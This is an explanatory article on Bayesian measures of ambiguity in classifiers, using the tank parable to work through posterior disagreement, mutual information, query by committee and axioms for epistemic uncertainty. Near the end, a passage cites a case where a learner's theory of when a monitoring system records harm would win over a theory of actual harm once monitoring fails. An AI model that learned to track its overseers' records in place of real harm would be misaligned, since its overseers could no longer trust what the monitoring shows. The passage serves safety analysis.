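# Bayesian posterior disagreement and mutual information as measures of ambiguity

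## Ambiguous training data and uncertainty over hypotheses

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, such as photographs, after training on examples that people have labelled. Often more than one rule fits the examples, and these rules may give different labels to a new input. A Bayesian classifier spreads probability over the rules that fit. Where the probable rules disagree about an input, the examples do not determine its label, and the classifier can refer the input to a person. The usual measure of this disagreement is the mutual information between the prediction and the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that determine which rule the model applies.

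### The tank parable

The standard illustration of ambiguous training data is a story about tanks, retold in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. In the story, the US army built a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well after so little training that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that every picture of a Soviet tank came from a sunny day and every picture of a US tank from a cloudy one, and that the network was sorting the pictures by brightness. A rule based on tank type and a rule based on brightness both fit the training set perfectly. The two rules conflict only on pictures that the set lacked, such as a US tank in sunshine.

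Taylor and colleagues call the story a parable, and it probably never happened. They take it from a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a legend. In that version, the network looked for tanks hidden in a wood and did not have to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects several decades of retellings, which contradict one another on the date, the place, the kind of tank and the feature that misled the network. It traces the legend to a meeting in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. There, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested that a tank-detecting network had only separated a bright picture from a dim one, though nobody seems to have shown that he was right.

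Similar failures do happen. The same essay quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol varied from day to day, and the classifier turned out to be using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. In medicine, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists diagnostic models that relied on the site a chest X-ray came from, the maker of an MRI scanner, or ink marks surgeons left on the skin.

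The essay nevertheless argues that the danger is exaggerated, partly because engineers now routinely standardise the brightness of training images or vary it at random. This is a good answer for brightness but a weaker one for cues that nobody thought to vary. Some cues are also hard to classify as mistakes, and the training images don't establish whether the user wanted a rule that relies on them. An ink mark on a mole, for example, records a doctor's concern, so a rule that uses it might do well in a clinic where doctors mark moles in the same way, and badly elsewhere.

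### What counts as an inductive ambiguity

Here, a hypothesis is a rule that maps inputs to label probabilities. An inductive ambiguity exists when several hypotheses fit the training data but disagree about a new input. Taylor and colleagues pose the problem of building systems that detect when a label is "highly under-determined from the training data" and query the user only when necessary. They take the term "inductive ambiguity" from Soares and Fallenstein's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which describes ambiguities as dimensions along which the training set gives no information.

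A classifier can locate a boundary precisely without noticing that its training data are ambiguous. In the Arbital wiki page *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, Yudkowsky (2015) uses a version of the tank story in which the sunny pictures are the ones with tanks. He imagines a classifier that has already settled on brightness. It might show the user featureless fields of pixels at intermediate light levels. The user, with no idea what is going on, labels them all "not tanks", and the classifier learns a very exact threshold for the wrong concept. Yudkowsky wants a system that recognises that the user could have been trying to convey more than one idea with the same examples.

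A system can also fail in the opposite way, by asking about everything. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) considers a system that learns from labelled examples which outcomes people value. Such a system might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation, and the programmers might lose interest before it asks whether the human-shaped things need brains. Any finite training set leaves countless dimensions unexplored, so a useful method has to give some hypotheses more weight than others before it compares them.

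### From prior to posterior

Bayesian inference supplies those weights by giving each hypothesis a probability. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) presents it as a graded form of version space learning, an older scheme that keeps every hypothesis that matches all the training labels and discards the rest.

Suppose the training set D holds twenty pictures, ten of Soviet tanks in sunshine and ten of US tanks under cloud, and the learner considers only three hypotheses. The type rule gives the label "US" probability 0.99 when the tank is American and 0.01 when it is Soviet. The brightness rule gives "US" probability 0.99 when the picture is dim and 0.01 when it is bright. The coin rule gives "US" probability 0.5 for every picture.

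The prior, written p(h), is the probability of a hypothesis h before training. With no preference among the three, each gets 1/3.

The likelihood, p(D | h), is the probability that h assigns to the labels in the training set. The type rule and the brightness rule both assign 0.99 to each of the twenty correct labels, so each has a likelihood of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The coin rule has a likelihood of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

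The posterior, p(h | D), is the probability of the hypothesis after training. Bayes' rule obtains it by multiplying prior and likelihood and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

p(h | D) = p(h) × p(D | h) / p(D)

The type rule's posterior probability is (1/3 × 0.82) / (1/3 × 0.82 + 1/3 × 0.82 + almost nothing), or about 0.5. The brightness rule's is also about 0.5, and the coin rule's is almost zero.

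Training has thus eliminated a bad hypothesis but has not changed the odds between the two good ones. Their likelihoods are equal, so the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors, and a thousand more pictures from the same two days would not change it. If the prior had favoured brightness four to one, perhaps because it is the simpler rule, the posterior would too. A single correctly labelled picture of a US tank in sunshine moves the odds from even to 99 to 1 in favour of the type rule, because the type rule gives that label a probability of 0.99 and the brightness rule gives it 0.01.

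To make a prediction, the learner averages over the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior:

p(y | x, D) = sum over h of p(h | D) × p(y | x, h)

where x is the new picture and y a possible label. For a US tank in sunshine, the probability of "US" is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5.

Entropy expresses how uncertain such a prediction is. For a distribution p over labels it is

H(p) = − sum over y of p(y) × log₂ p(y)

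and the logarithm to base 2 makes the unit the bit. Two equally likely labels give 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give about 0.08 bits.

### Two photographs with the same average

A second photograph is too blurred for anyone to make out the tank, and its light is halfway between that of the two days. Neither the outline nor the brightness helps, so both rules give 0.5. The light has to be intermediate because the brightness rule would otherwise label even a blurred picture with full confidence. The table gives the probability of "US" for this picture, for the US tank in sunshine, and for an ordinary picture like those in the training set.

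| Picture | Type rule | Brightness rule | Posterior average | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tank under cloud | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |
| US tank in sunshine | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| Blurred tank, middling light | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit |

The average and its entropy are the same for the last two pictures, but the reasons for the uncertainty differ. For the tank in sunshine, each rule gives a nearly certain answer, but the learner does not know which rule is right. Even if the learner knew the right rule, it could not name the tank in the blurred picture.

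TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification* traces "epistemic" to the Greek for knowledge and "aleatoric" to the Latin for dice. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty a learner attributes to chance in the outcome, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast the toss of a coin with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may give even odds in both cases, but can remove only the uncertainty about the word by checking a dictionary.

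They also show that averaging over the posterior erases the difference in general. A learner who knows that a coin is fair predicts heads with probability 1/2, and so does a learner who considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally probable. The two differ in how spread out their hypotheses are, and averaging removes that information. Mutual information recovers it by comparing the entropy of the average prediction with the entropies of the individual hypotheses' predictions. It is high for the tank in sunshine and zero for the blurred one.

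The distinction may not matter if the classifier must name a label at once, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often make a similar argument. It matters once the classifier can decline to answer or ask for help. A person who labels the tank in sunshine settles the conflict between the rules for that picture and every later one like it. But nobody can label the blurred tank by looking at it, and a label from some other source would not favour either rule.

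Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, describe epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data can explain away. In the tank case, no number of pictures from the same two days is enough, because the data have to include a case on which the rules differ. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, dispute the dividing line between the two kinds of uncertainty and argue that the standard view of them rests on spurious associations.

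### The right variables

Taylor and colleagues expected Bayesian classifiers to detect the tank ambiguity without special instruction, provided they had "the right variables". Their example is a variable L for how relevant light levels are to the label. A classifier with uncertainty about L could automatically become especially uncertain about pictures whose label depends on L.

A small model shows how this would work. Let t(x) be the probability of "US" under the type rule and b(x) the probability under the brightness rule, and let L run from 0 (light is irrelevant) to 1 (only light matters):

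p(US | x, L) = (1 − L) × t(x) + L × b(x)

Each value of L is then a hypothesis. On every training picture, t(x) and b(x) are equal, so L cancels out and the likelihood is the same for all values of L. The posterior over L therefore equals the prior. On the US tank in sunshine, the formula becomes 0.99 − 0.98 × L. If the prior spreads L evenly between 0 and 1, the hypotheses clearly disagree, with predictions spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.99. Fixing L at 1 removes it from the model, which then gives the same picture a probability of 0.01 with no disagreement.

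Much the same happens to a learner that keeps only the most probable hypothesis, a common shortcut when averaging takes too much computation. With a prior that slightly favours brightness, this learner labels the tank in sunshine "Soviet" with 99% confidence, and nothing in its output marks the picture as unusual. Ordinary neural network training also ends with a single setting of the weights. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes this as the typical outcome even when the data don't favour one explanation over another.

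Taylor and colleagues called it quite difficult in practice to have the right variables and to maintain the probability distribution over them efficiently. They wanted to know under what conditions a Bayesian classifier would identify the ambiguities that matter. The method's value depends on the answers to two questions that follow from this.

One question is whether inputs with high mutual information are those on which well-supported rules conflict, and whether inputs with low mutual information are those whose label the training data actually settle. Taylor and colleagues treated disagreement among hypotheses as only one way to represent ambiguity. A system could instead hold a joint distribution over the answers to all possible queries, with no explicit hypotheses to compare.

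The other is whether the posteriors that people can compute in practice contain the competing rules. Theoretical results are somewhat reassuring in simple cases. In "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, a non-Bayesian relative of the method, the learner answers only when all its plausible hypotheses roughly agree and otherwise asks for the label. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk, explains that such a learner can avoid serious errors with high probability while asking for only a limited number of labels. The result covers small finite sets of hypotheses and low-dimensional linear ones, and assumes that the true hypothesis is in the set.

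The amount of ambiguity also depends on the choice of hypothesis set. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which every hypothesis is a rectangle, with positive labels inside and negative ones outside. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, all the rectangles that fit the training points agree on the labels of two of three new points. If the rectangles may tilt, those that fit the same training points disagree on all three.

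Neural networks are at the flexible end of this range. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think it safe to assume that a deep network can express the best rule or a close approximation, which leaves uncertainty about which of its many possible rules is the right one. For the tank classifier, some settings of the weights probably produce each of the two rules. But nobody can average over all the settings, so practical methods use a sample or a simplified distribution. If a method draws ten networks and all ten sort by brightness, they will all classify the US tank in sunshine as Soviet, and the measured disagreement will be zero.

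## Mutual information between a prediction and the model's parameters

The measure that separates the tank in sunshine from the blurred tank comes from the design of experiments. Before running an experiment, a statistician wants to know how much they are likely to learn from the result. The same question arises for every picture when a classifier can request labels from a person.

### How much a label would teach

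The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure of what an experiment adds to our knowledge in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He intended it for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to make a decision. A prior distribution over the unknown parameters describes what the experimenter already knows, and the fall in entropy from prior to posterior measures what the result adds. Statisticians use Lindley's measure to design experiments and, according to *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010), to develop priors and likelihoods.

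For a classifier, the experiment consists of asking for the label of an input x. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, so that each setting of θ is one hypothesis. Before the answer, the learner's uncertainty about θ is the entropy of the posterior, H(θ | D). After the answer y, it is H(θ | y, x, D). The learner doesn't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the possible labels, weighting each by its own prediction:

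expected gain = H(θ | D) − sum over y of p(y | x, D) × H(θ | y, x, D)

Suppose the two tank rules give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.99 and 0.01, to allow for an occasional wrong label. Each rule still has a posterior probability of one half, so the entropy over rules is 1 bit. If a person labels the tank in sunshine "US", the probability of the type rule rises to 0.95 and that of the brightness rule falls to 0.05, which leaves 0.286 bits of entropy. The answer "Soviet" would swap the two probabilities and leave the same entropy. The expected gain is therefore 1 − 0.286, or 0.714 bits. For the blurred tank, both rules give each label a probability of 0.5, so neither answer would change the rules' probabilities and the expected gain is zero.

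The gain is an average over answers and is never negative, but a single answer can leave the learner less certain. If the posterior had favoured the brightness rule 19 to 1, the label "US" would have brought the odds back to even and raised the entropy from 0.286 bits to 1 bit.

David MacKay applied this approach to selecting training data in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992). He derived three criteria, each measuring information about something different, and warned that all of them assume a correct hypothesis space, which he thought might be their main weakness. In the tank example, if the army actually sorted its pictures by turret shape and neither rule used turrets, a new label would still move probability from one wrong rule to the other. Under the formula, that would be a gain of up to 0.714 bits.

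### From entropies of weights to entropies of labels

The calculation is quick with two rules, but a neural network may have millions of weights. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues describe two obstacles in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). First, the entropy of a distribution over so many parameters is usually intractable, and estimates of it from samples tend to be biased. In models with infinitely many parameters, this entropy is not well defined. Second, the formula needs a new posterior for every possible label of every candidate. With 10,000 unlabelled pictures and two possible labels, choosing the first picture to ask about takes 20,000 updates.

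The expected gain is the mutual information between the label and the parameters. Mutual information is symmetric, which removes both obstacles.

1. Write out the two entropies in the expected gain. Their difference is the average, over hypotheses and labels, of log₂ [p(θ | y, x, D) / p(θ | D)]. This ratio is the factor by which the label y changes the probability of the hypothesis θ.

2. Apply Bayes' rule, which makes that factor equal to p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, D). For the tank in sunshine, the label "US" raises the type rule from 0.5 to 0.95, a factor of 1.9. The type rule gives "US" a probability of 0.95 and the average prediction gives it 0.5, which is again a factor of 1.9.

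3. Split the logarithm of the new ratio into two parts and average each. The result is

I(y; θ | x, D) = H(y | x, D) − average over θ of H(y | x, θ)

The term H(y | x, D) is the predictive entropy, which is the entropy of the prediction after averaging over the posterior. The other term is the expected conditional entropy, which is the average entropy of the predictions made by individual hypotheses. Both terms use only entropies of labels, and with two labels, each entropy takes one line of arithmetic. The posterior depends only on the existing training data, so the same posterior can be used for all 10,000 pictures.

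Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) is Houlsby and colleagues' name for the rule of asking for the label with the highest mutual information. The rule selects inputs on which the model as a whole is uncertain but individual settings of the parameters give confident predictions. The table shows the formula's results for the two earlier pictures and for a third, which shows a clear outline of a US tank in light halfway between that of the two days.

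| Picture | Type rule | Brightness rule | Predictive entropy | Expected conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tank in sunshine | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Blurred tank, middling light | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Clear US tank, middling light | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

The third picture is a useful check on the derivation because it gives the same answer from different numbers. Calculated from the labels, the mutual information is 0.85 − 0.64 = 0.21 bits. The entropy over the rules starts at 1 bit and falls on average to 0.79, which is also a difference of 0.21 bits.

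An older method, maximum entropy sampling, ranks inputs by predictive entropy alone, so it ranks the blurred tank and the tank in sunshine equally. This does no harm when the noise is the same for every input, because the expected conditional entropy is then constant and doesn't affect the ranking. In classification, the noise usually varies between inputs. Houlsby and colleagues found that maximum entropy sampling did badly on an artificial data set with a block of noisy points along the class boundary. But it matched BALD on many of their real data sets, which they took as a sign that those data contained little noise.

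The two calculations agree only if the learner updates its posterior exactly. If the posterior is approximate, the calculation from label entropies gives the information gain from updating that approximation exactly. Calculating from parameter entropies usually requires approximating the updated posterior as well, which adds further error. Houlsby and colleagues saw this effect in the Informative Vector Machine, an earlier method for choosing training points for Gaussian processes. The method uses the labels when choosing points, and on the noisy data it tended to select noisy points from a single class. The rapid fall in its measured entropy was an artefact.

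The formula can also be restricted to the parameters that matter. Suppose a model has a parameter for the relevance of light and another for the contrast of the camera, and the user cares only about the first. Houlsby and colleagues average the prediction over the unwanted parameter before taking the entropy in the second term. Uncertainty about contrast then counts as noise rather than disagreement. However, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) object in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that information about parameters may have little bearing on the predictions a user will need.

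### Distance from the average prediction

Mutual information also has a geometric reading. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution p lies from a distribution q:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over y of p(y) × log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The ratio in step 2 of the derivation already has this form, so averaging it over labels and then over hypotheses gives

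I(y; θ | x, D) = average over θ of KL( p(y | x, θ) ‖ p(y | x, D) )

Mutual information is therefore the average distance of the hypotheses' predictions from their mean. For the tank in sunshine, each rule's prediction is 0.714 bits from the even split. For a finite set of models, this quantity is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with the posterior probabilities as weights.

This form shows that the measure is zero only when every hypothesis with any posterior weight gives the same label probabilities. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) proves that mutual information tends to zero as the training set grows. The main conditions are that the model can represent the true probabilities and that training converges on parameters that do so. More tank pictures from the same two days would not meet the second condition.

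The mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the label, so with C possible labels it is at most log₂ C bits. With M equally weighted models, it is also at most log₂ M bits. Two equally weighted models that confidently predict different labels come close to 1 bit, and making them more confident adds almost nothing.

Some researchers prefer to compare the models with one another instead of with their mean. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reviews a measure that averages the KL divergence over all pairs of models. It equals the mutual information plus the average KL divergence of the mean from each model, so it is never smaller than the mutual information. For the tank in sunshine, it is 1.91 bits. If the rules gave 0.9999 and 0.0001, it would rise to 6.6 bits, while mutual information would rise only from 0.714 to 0.999 bits. The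 pairwise measure responds more strongly to disagreement, but a single model that puts almost no probability on one label can dominate the score. It also takes more computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models.

### Query by committee

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) reaches a similar idea by counting votes among rules. It assumes that each rule gives a definite label and that the teacher never makes mistakes, so the posterior is uniform over the version space, the set of rules that match every training label. Any new input divides this set into rules that answer "yes" and rules that answer "no". The expected information gain from asking for the input's label is the entropy of that division, which is highest, at 1 bit, when the input splits the set in half.

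Measuring the two halves directly is usually impossible, so Seung and colleagues draw a committee of an even number of rules at random from the version space and look for an input on which theVotes are tied. As the committee grows, the inputs it selects come closer to dividing the version space exactly in half.

They illustrate the benefit with a game in which the learner must find a number between 0 and 1 by proposing values and hearing whether each is too high or too low. Ten questions that each halve the range narrow it to 1/1024 of its original width. Random proposals soon fall mostly outside the remaining range, where the answer is already known, so the error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of questions. More generally, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) proved in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that, for committees of two, the prediction error falls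 exponentially if the information gained per question stays above some positive floor.

Query by committee is the noise-free case of mutual information. A rule that always gives a definite label has a conditional entropy of zero, so the mutual information equals the predictive entropy. When the rules give probabilities instead, counting votes can overstate their disagreement. Suppose one rule gives "US" a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49. The vote is a tie, which suggests one bit of disagreement, but the mutual information is about 0.0003 bits. Houlsby and colleagues found that vote counting did poorly on their noisy artificial data for this reason, though on other data it often did nearly as well.

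Later versions of query by committee kept the members' predicted probabilities. In *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification* (1998), McCallum and Nigam adapted the method to documents and took into account how common each kind of document was in the unlabelled pool. The library scikit-activeml cites both their paper and the original one for its version of the method. It scores each input by the average KL divergence of the members' predicted distributions from their mean, which equals the mutual information when the members are weighted equally.

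### Estimating the measure from samples

In practice, a program draws a limited number of models from an exact or approximate posterior. The estimate for an input x takes five steps.

1. Draw M settings of the parameters, θ₁ to θ_M. The same settings serve for every input.
2. Run the model on x once with each setting, and keep the full list of label probabilities, p_m(y).
3. Average the M lists label by label to obtain the mean prediction, and compute its entropy.
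4. Compute the entropy of each p_m separately, and average the M results.
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from the result of step 3.

Suppose that of ten networks, seven give "US" a probability of 0.9 and three give it 0.2. The mean prediction is 0.69, which has an entropy of 0.89 bits. The individual predictions have entropies of 0.47 bits for each of the seven networks and 0.72 bits for each of the three, an average of 0.54 bits. The estimated mutual information is the difference, 0.35 bits, though small samples bias such estimates.

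The program must keep the probabilities in step 2 rather than replace them with labels drawn from them. Suppose the program instead drew two models at random, let each produce a label according to its probabilities, and counted how often the labels differed. Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that this rate reflects total uncertainty, much as predictive entropy does. The labels would differ half the time both for the tank in sunshine, where the rules conflict, and for the blurred tank, where the rules agree completely.

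### Variance in place of entropy

When the output is a number and not a label, the usual substitute for entropy is variance. Depeweg and colleagues, in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights. Their networks also had random inputs that let them represent complicated noise. For variance, the separation follows from a standard identity, the law of total variance:

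Var(y | x, D) = average over θ of Var(y | x, θ) + variance over θ of the mean of y given x and θ

The average of the variances corresponds to the expected conditional entropy. The variance of the means measures disagreement and takes the place of mutual information.

Suppose a model estimates the distance to a tank from a photograph. Two equally weighted hypotheses predict 400 and 460 metres, each with a standard deviation of 20 metres. The average variance is 20², or 400. The two means each lie 30 metres from their average of 430, so their variance is 900, and the total variance is 1,300. The formula applies directly to an ensemble if each network outputs a mean and a variance. The entropy of the averaged prediction is harder to compute because a mixture of Gaussians has no closed-form entropy.

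The variance of the means does not depend on the noise around them. If each hypothesis had a standard deviation of 300 metres, that variance would still be 900. But one measurement of the distance would barely help identify the right hypothesis, and the mutual information would be below 0.01 bits.

The variance formula also misses any disagreement that leaves the means equal. For example, under one hypothesis the outcome might be −1 or +1 with equal probability, while under another it is 0 with probability 3/4, and −2 or +2 with probability 1/8 each. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the formula gives a disagreement of zero. Yet the two hypotheses have no outcome in common, so a single observation would settle which is right. With equal weights, the mutual information is 1 bit, the most that two hypotheses allow. Variance is safer when every hypothesis is a bell curve of about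 the same width, because then they can differ only in their means.

Guilhoto and colleagues tested the difference on a simulated chain of five particles, each with two resting positions, −1 and +1. Random noise can push a particle between them, so two networks may predict the same average position but disagree about whether the particle will be at one, the other, or possibly either. The networks output mixtures of bell curves, whose entropy has no exact formula. The researchers therefore computed a lower bound on the mutual information by taking a lower bound on the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtracting upper bounds on the entropies of the single networks.

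They then used each measure to choose which simulations to run. After 1,100 labels, networks trained on simulations chosen with the mutual information bound had a test error (negative log-likelihood) of 71, compared with 122 for the variance of the means and 518 for random choices. On another simulated problem, where the output was a single number, the bound and the variance gave similar errors, 1.99 and 2.06. All three test problems were synthetic, and they chose them because the outcomes have several peaks, the case that variance handles worst.

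## Conflict, ignorance and the weight of each hypothesis

An exact posterior removes approximation errors, but mutual information can still be misleading in two ways. It can be lower for a learner with no information about an input than for one that has narrowed the possibilities to two opposed rules. A rule that fits every training example may also add almost nothing to mutual information if its prior probability was low.

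### Six axioms and a coin

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) approaches the first problem by listing properties that measures of uncertainty should have. The properties concern second-order distributions, which are probability distributions over probability distributions of labels. For a coin, the label distribution is a single number, the probability of heads, and the second-order distribution is the learner's belief about that number. A posterior over hypotheses gives a second-order distribution for every input, because each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the labels and the posterior weights the hypotheses.

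In the usual interpretation, predictive entropy measures total uncertainty, expected conditional entropy measures the aleatoric part, and mutual information measures the epistemic part.

- A0: no measure is ever negative.
- A1: epistemic uncertainty is zero when the learner is sure of the label probabilities.
- A2: epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when every label distribution is equally plausible.
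- A3: spreading a belief out around the same mean does not lower epistemic or total uncertainty. In the strict version, it raises both.
- A4: moving a belief towards even odds, without changing its shape, does not lower aleatoric or total uncertainty. This axiom also has a strict version.
- A5: moving a belief without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

Mutual information violates A2. Suppose a learner considers every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Its average prediction is 0.5, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. The entropies of the individual biases average 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits of mutual information. Suppose a second learner is sure that the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and considers the two hypotheses equally likely. Neither hypothesis has any entropy, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. Wimmer and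 colleagues consider this ordering backwards, because the second learner knows something substantial about the coin, while the first supposedly knows nothing and yet attributes nearly three quarters of its uncertainty to chance.

Mutual information also violates A5. Wimmer and colleagues compare a belief spread evenly over biases from 0.3 to 0.7 with one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85. They report values of 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the formula gives 0.039 and 0.043. This difference is much smaller but still violates A5. The value rises because tosses of a coin with a bias near 0 or 1 are less noisy, so one toss gives more information about the bias.

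Their third charge, that mutual information violates A3, is mistaken. Their example compares an even split between biases of 0.45 and 0.95 with the uniform belief, but these have different means, so A3 doesn't apply. Spreading a belief without changing its mean leaves the predictive entropy the same. It also moves probability towards more extreme biases, which lowers the average entropy of the individual hypotheses, so the mutual information rises. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), which Wimmer co-wrote, lists A3 among the axioms that a label-by-label version of the entropy measures satisfies. With two labels, the epistemic part of that version is twice the mutual information.

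No measure of epistemic uncertainty can satisfy both A2 and the strict form of A3. If we replace each bias b in the uniform belief with two certainties, "always heads" with probability b and "always tails" with probability 1 − b, the mean stays at 0.5 and the belief spreads out into the even split. The strict A3 therefore requires the even split to have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform belief, but A2 doesn't allow any belief to have more than the uniform belief.

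### Conflict as the target

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics and conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. This may be an advantage for a detector of rival rules. In *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) defend the even split as the case of highest epistemic uncertainty. They imagine a machine with a button that lights either a red or a green lamp. A user who has not yet pressed the button believes that the same lamp will light every time. The first press will remove all the uncertainty, so the uncertainty should be at its maximum before it. They argue that epistemic uncertainty about a prediction depends on how much the possible models differ in their outputs, not on how many models are possible.

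Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023) take the same position on the maximum in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*. Two of them, Sale and Hüllermeier, had helped write the original axioms. The revised axioms assign the highest epistemic uncertainty to an even split among hypotheses that are each certain of a different label, and they require a maximum at the uniform belief only for total uncertainty.

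The defence works well for high values, such as that of the US tank in sunshine, where one label separates the two rules. It works less well for low values. The uniform belief about a coin puts half its weight on biases that favour heads and half on biases that favour tails, as the even split does, but a detector that flags cases above 0.5 bits for help would catch only the even split.

This can happen with the tank pictures. In the model with a variable L for the relevance of light, an even prior over L spreads the predictions for the tank in sunshine evenly between 0.01 and 0.99, and the mutual information is 0.26 bits. If the learner considers only the two extreme rules, which give 0.99 and 0.01, the mutual information is 0.92 bits. The picture, the training data and the average prediction are the same in both models. The value is lower in the first model because it also contains intermediate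 rules, which give both labels a substantial probability.

A low value also does not mean that there is little left to learn, because mutual information measures only how much we expect to learn from the next label. Under the uniform belief, we expect to learn 0.28 bits from one toss of the coin, a total of 0.48 bits from two tosses, and about 2.7 bits from a hundred. Under the even split, we learn 1 bit from the first toss and nothing from the rest.

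A cautious classifier should therefore not answer just because mutual information is low. It can require low predictive entropy before answering and use mutual information to decide whether an uncertain case is worth asking about. The entropy requirement keeps it from answering under the uniform belief, whose predictive entropy is 1 bit. The requirement does not help when a rival rule has very little weight, because predictive entropy is then also low.

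### Rivals with low prior odds

Rules that fit the training data equally well keep their prior odds, as the two tank rules did. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where this would be dangerous. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when a monitoring system records harm. The two agree on every observation while the monitoring works, so their odds stay the same. If the monitoring fails, the data will tend to favour the theory about records, because the data come from the records.

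The effect of the odds on mutual information is easy to calculate when the rules are certain and opposed. Let w be the posterior weight of the type rule, and suppose it gives the tank in sunshine a probability of 1 of being American, while the brightness rule gives it 0. As in query by committee, the mutual information then equals the predictive entropy:

I = − w log₂ w − (1 − w) log₂ (1 − w)

This is the binary entropy of w. It is 1 bit at a weight of 0.5, 0.469 at 0.1, 0.081 at 0.01 and 0.011 at 0.001. The two rules contradict each other equally at all four weights. If a person labelled the picture "US", that answer would eliminate the brightness rule. At a weight of 0.001, the expected gain is small only because the learner gives that answer a probability of one in a thousand.

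Low weight can also distort the order in which a learner asks its questions. Suppose the rules give "US" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the type rule has a weight of 0.01. The mutual information for the tank in sunshine is then 0.037 bits. The learner would first ask about a picture on which two equally weighted rules give 0.65 and 0.35, because its mutual information is 0.066 bits, even though those rules disagree much less.

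A prior that favours simple rules can easily produce such weights. One standard form halves a rule's prior probability for every extra binary digit in its shortest description. A rule that takes ten more digits to describe than its rival is therefore 1,024 times less probable, which gives it a weight of about 0.001. Average brightness is one sum over the pixels, whereas a rule for telling tanks apart has to recognise hulls and turrets from any angle. The difference in description length could run to thousands of digits, which would make the mutual information too small for a computer to distinguish from zero.

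Taylor and colleagues likewise expect a classifier to find very simple boundaries such as brightness, and Arbital's page on ambiguous inductions expects brightness to be the first concept learned. Neither expectation comes from measuring a network's prior. A neural network's prior over rules follows from the prior over its weights, so a rule that many settings of the weights produce has a high probability. How strongly the prior over rules favours simple ones determines how much mutual information remains when the intended rule is complicated.

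Arguably, nothing has gone wrong here. If the prior is sound, a rival with a weight of 0.001 is right once in a thousand such cases, and a busy user may not want to be asked about it. Where mistakes are very harmful, the learner can compare the harm of a wrong label directly with the burden of asking. At that weight, a question is worthwhile if the harm would be more than a thousand times the burden. Mutual information leaves out the harm of mistakes, so a threshold on it is a poor substitute for this comparison.

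The argument fails if the prior is not sound, and a prior based on simplicity gives no reason to think that the simpler rule is the one the user meant. Someone who collects photographs of tanks, for example, is probably interested in tanks. The goal on Arbital's page is for a system to notice both possible meanings, even though one is far simpler, and a better prior might make that possible. In a comment on the page, a reader suggests that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say when shown the two classifications. The reply in another comment is that a system still using induction to learn what a user is, or wants, can't assume it has already solved this problem.

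### Other scores for disagreement

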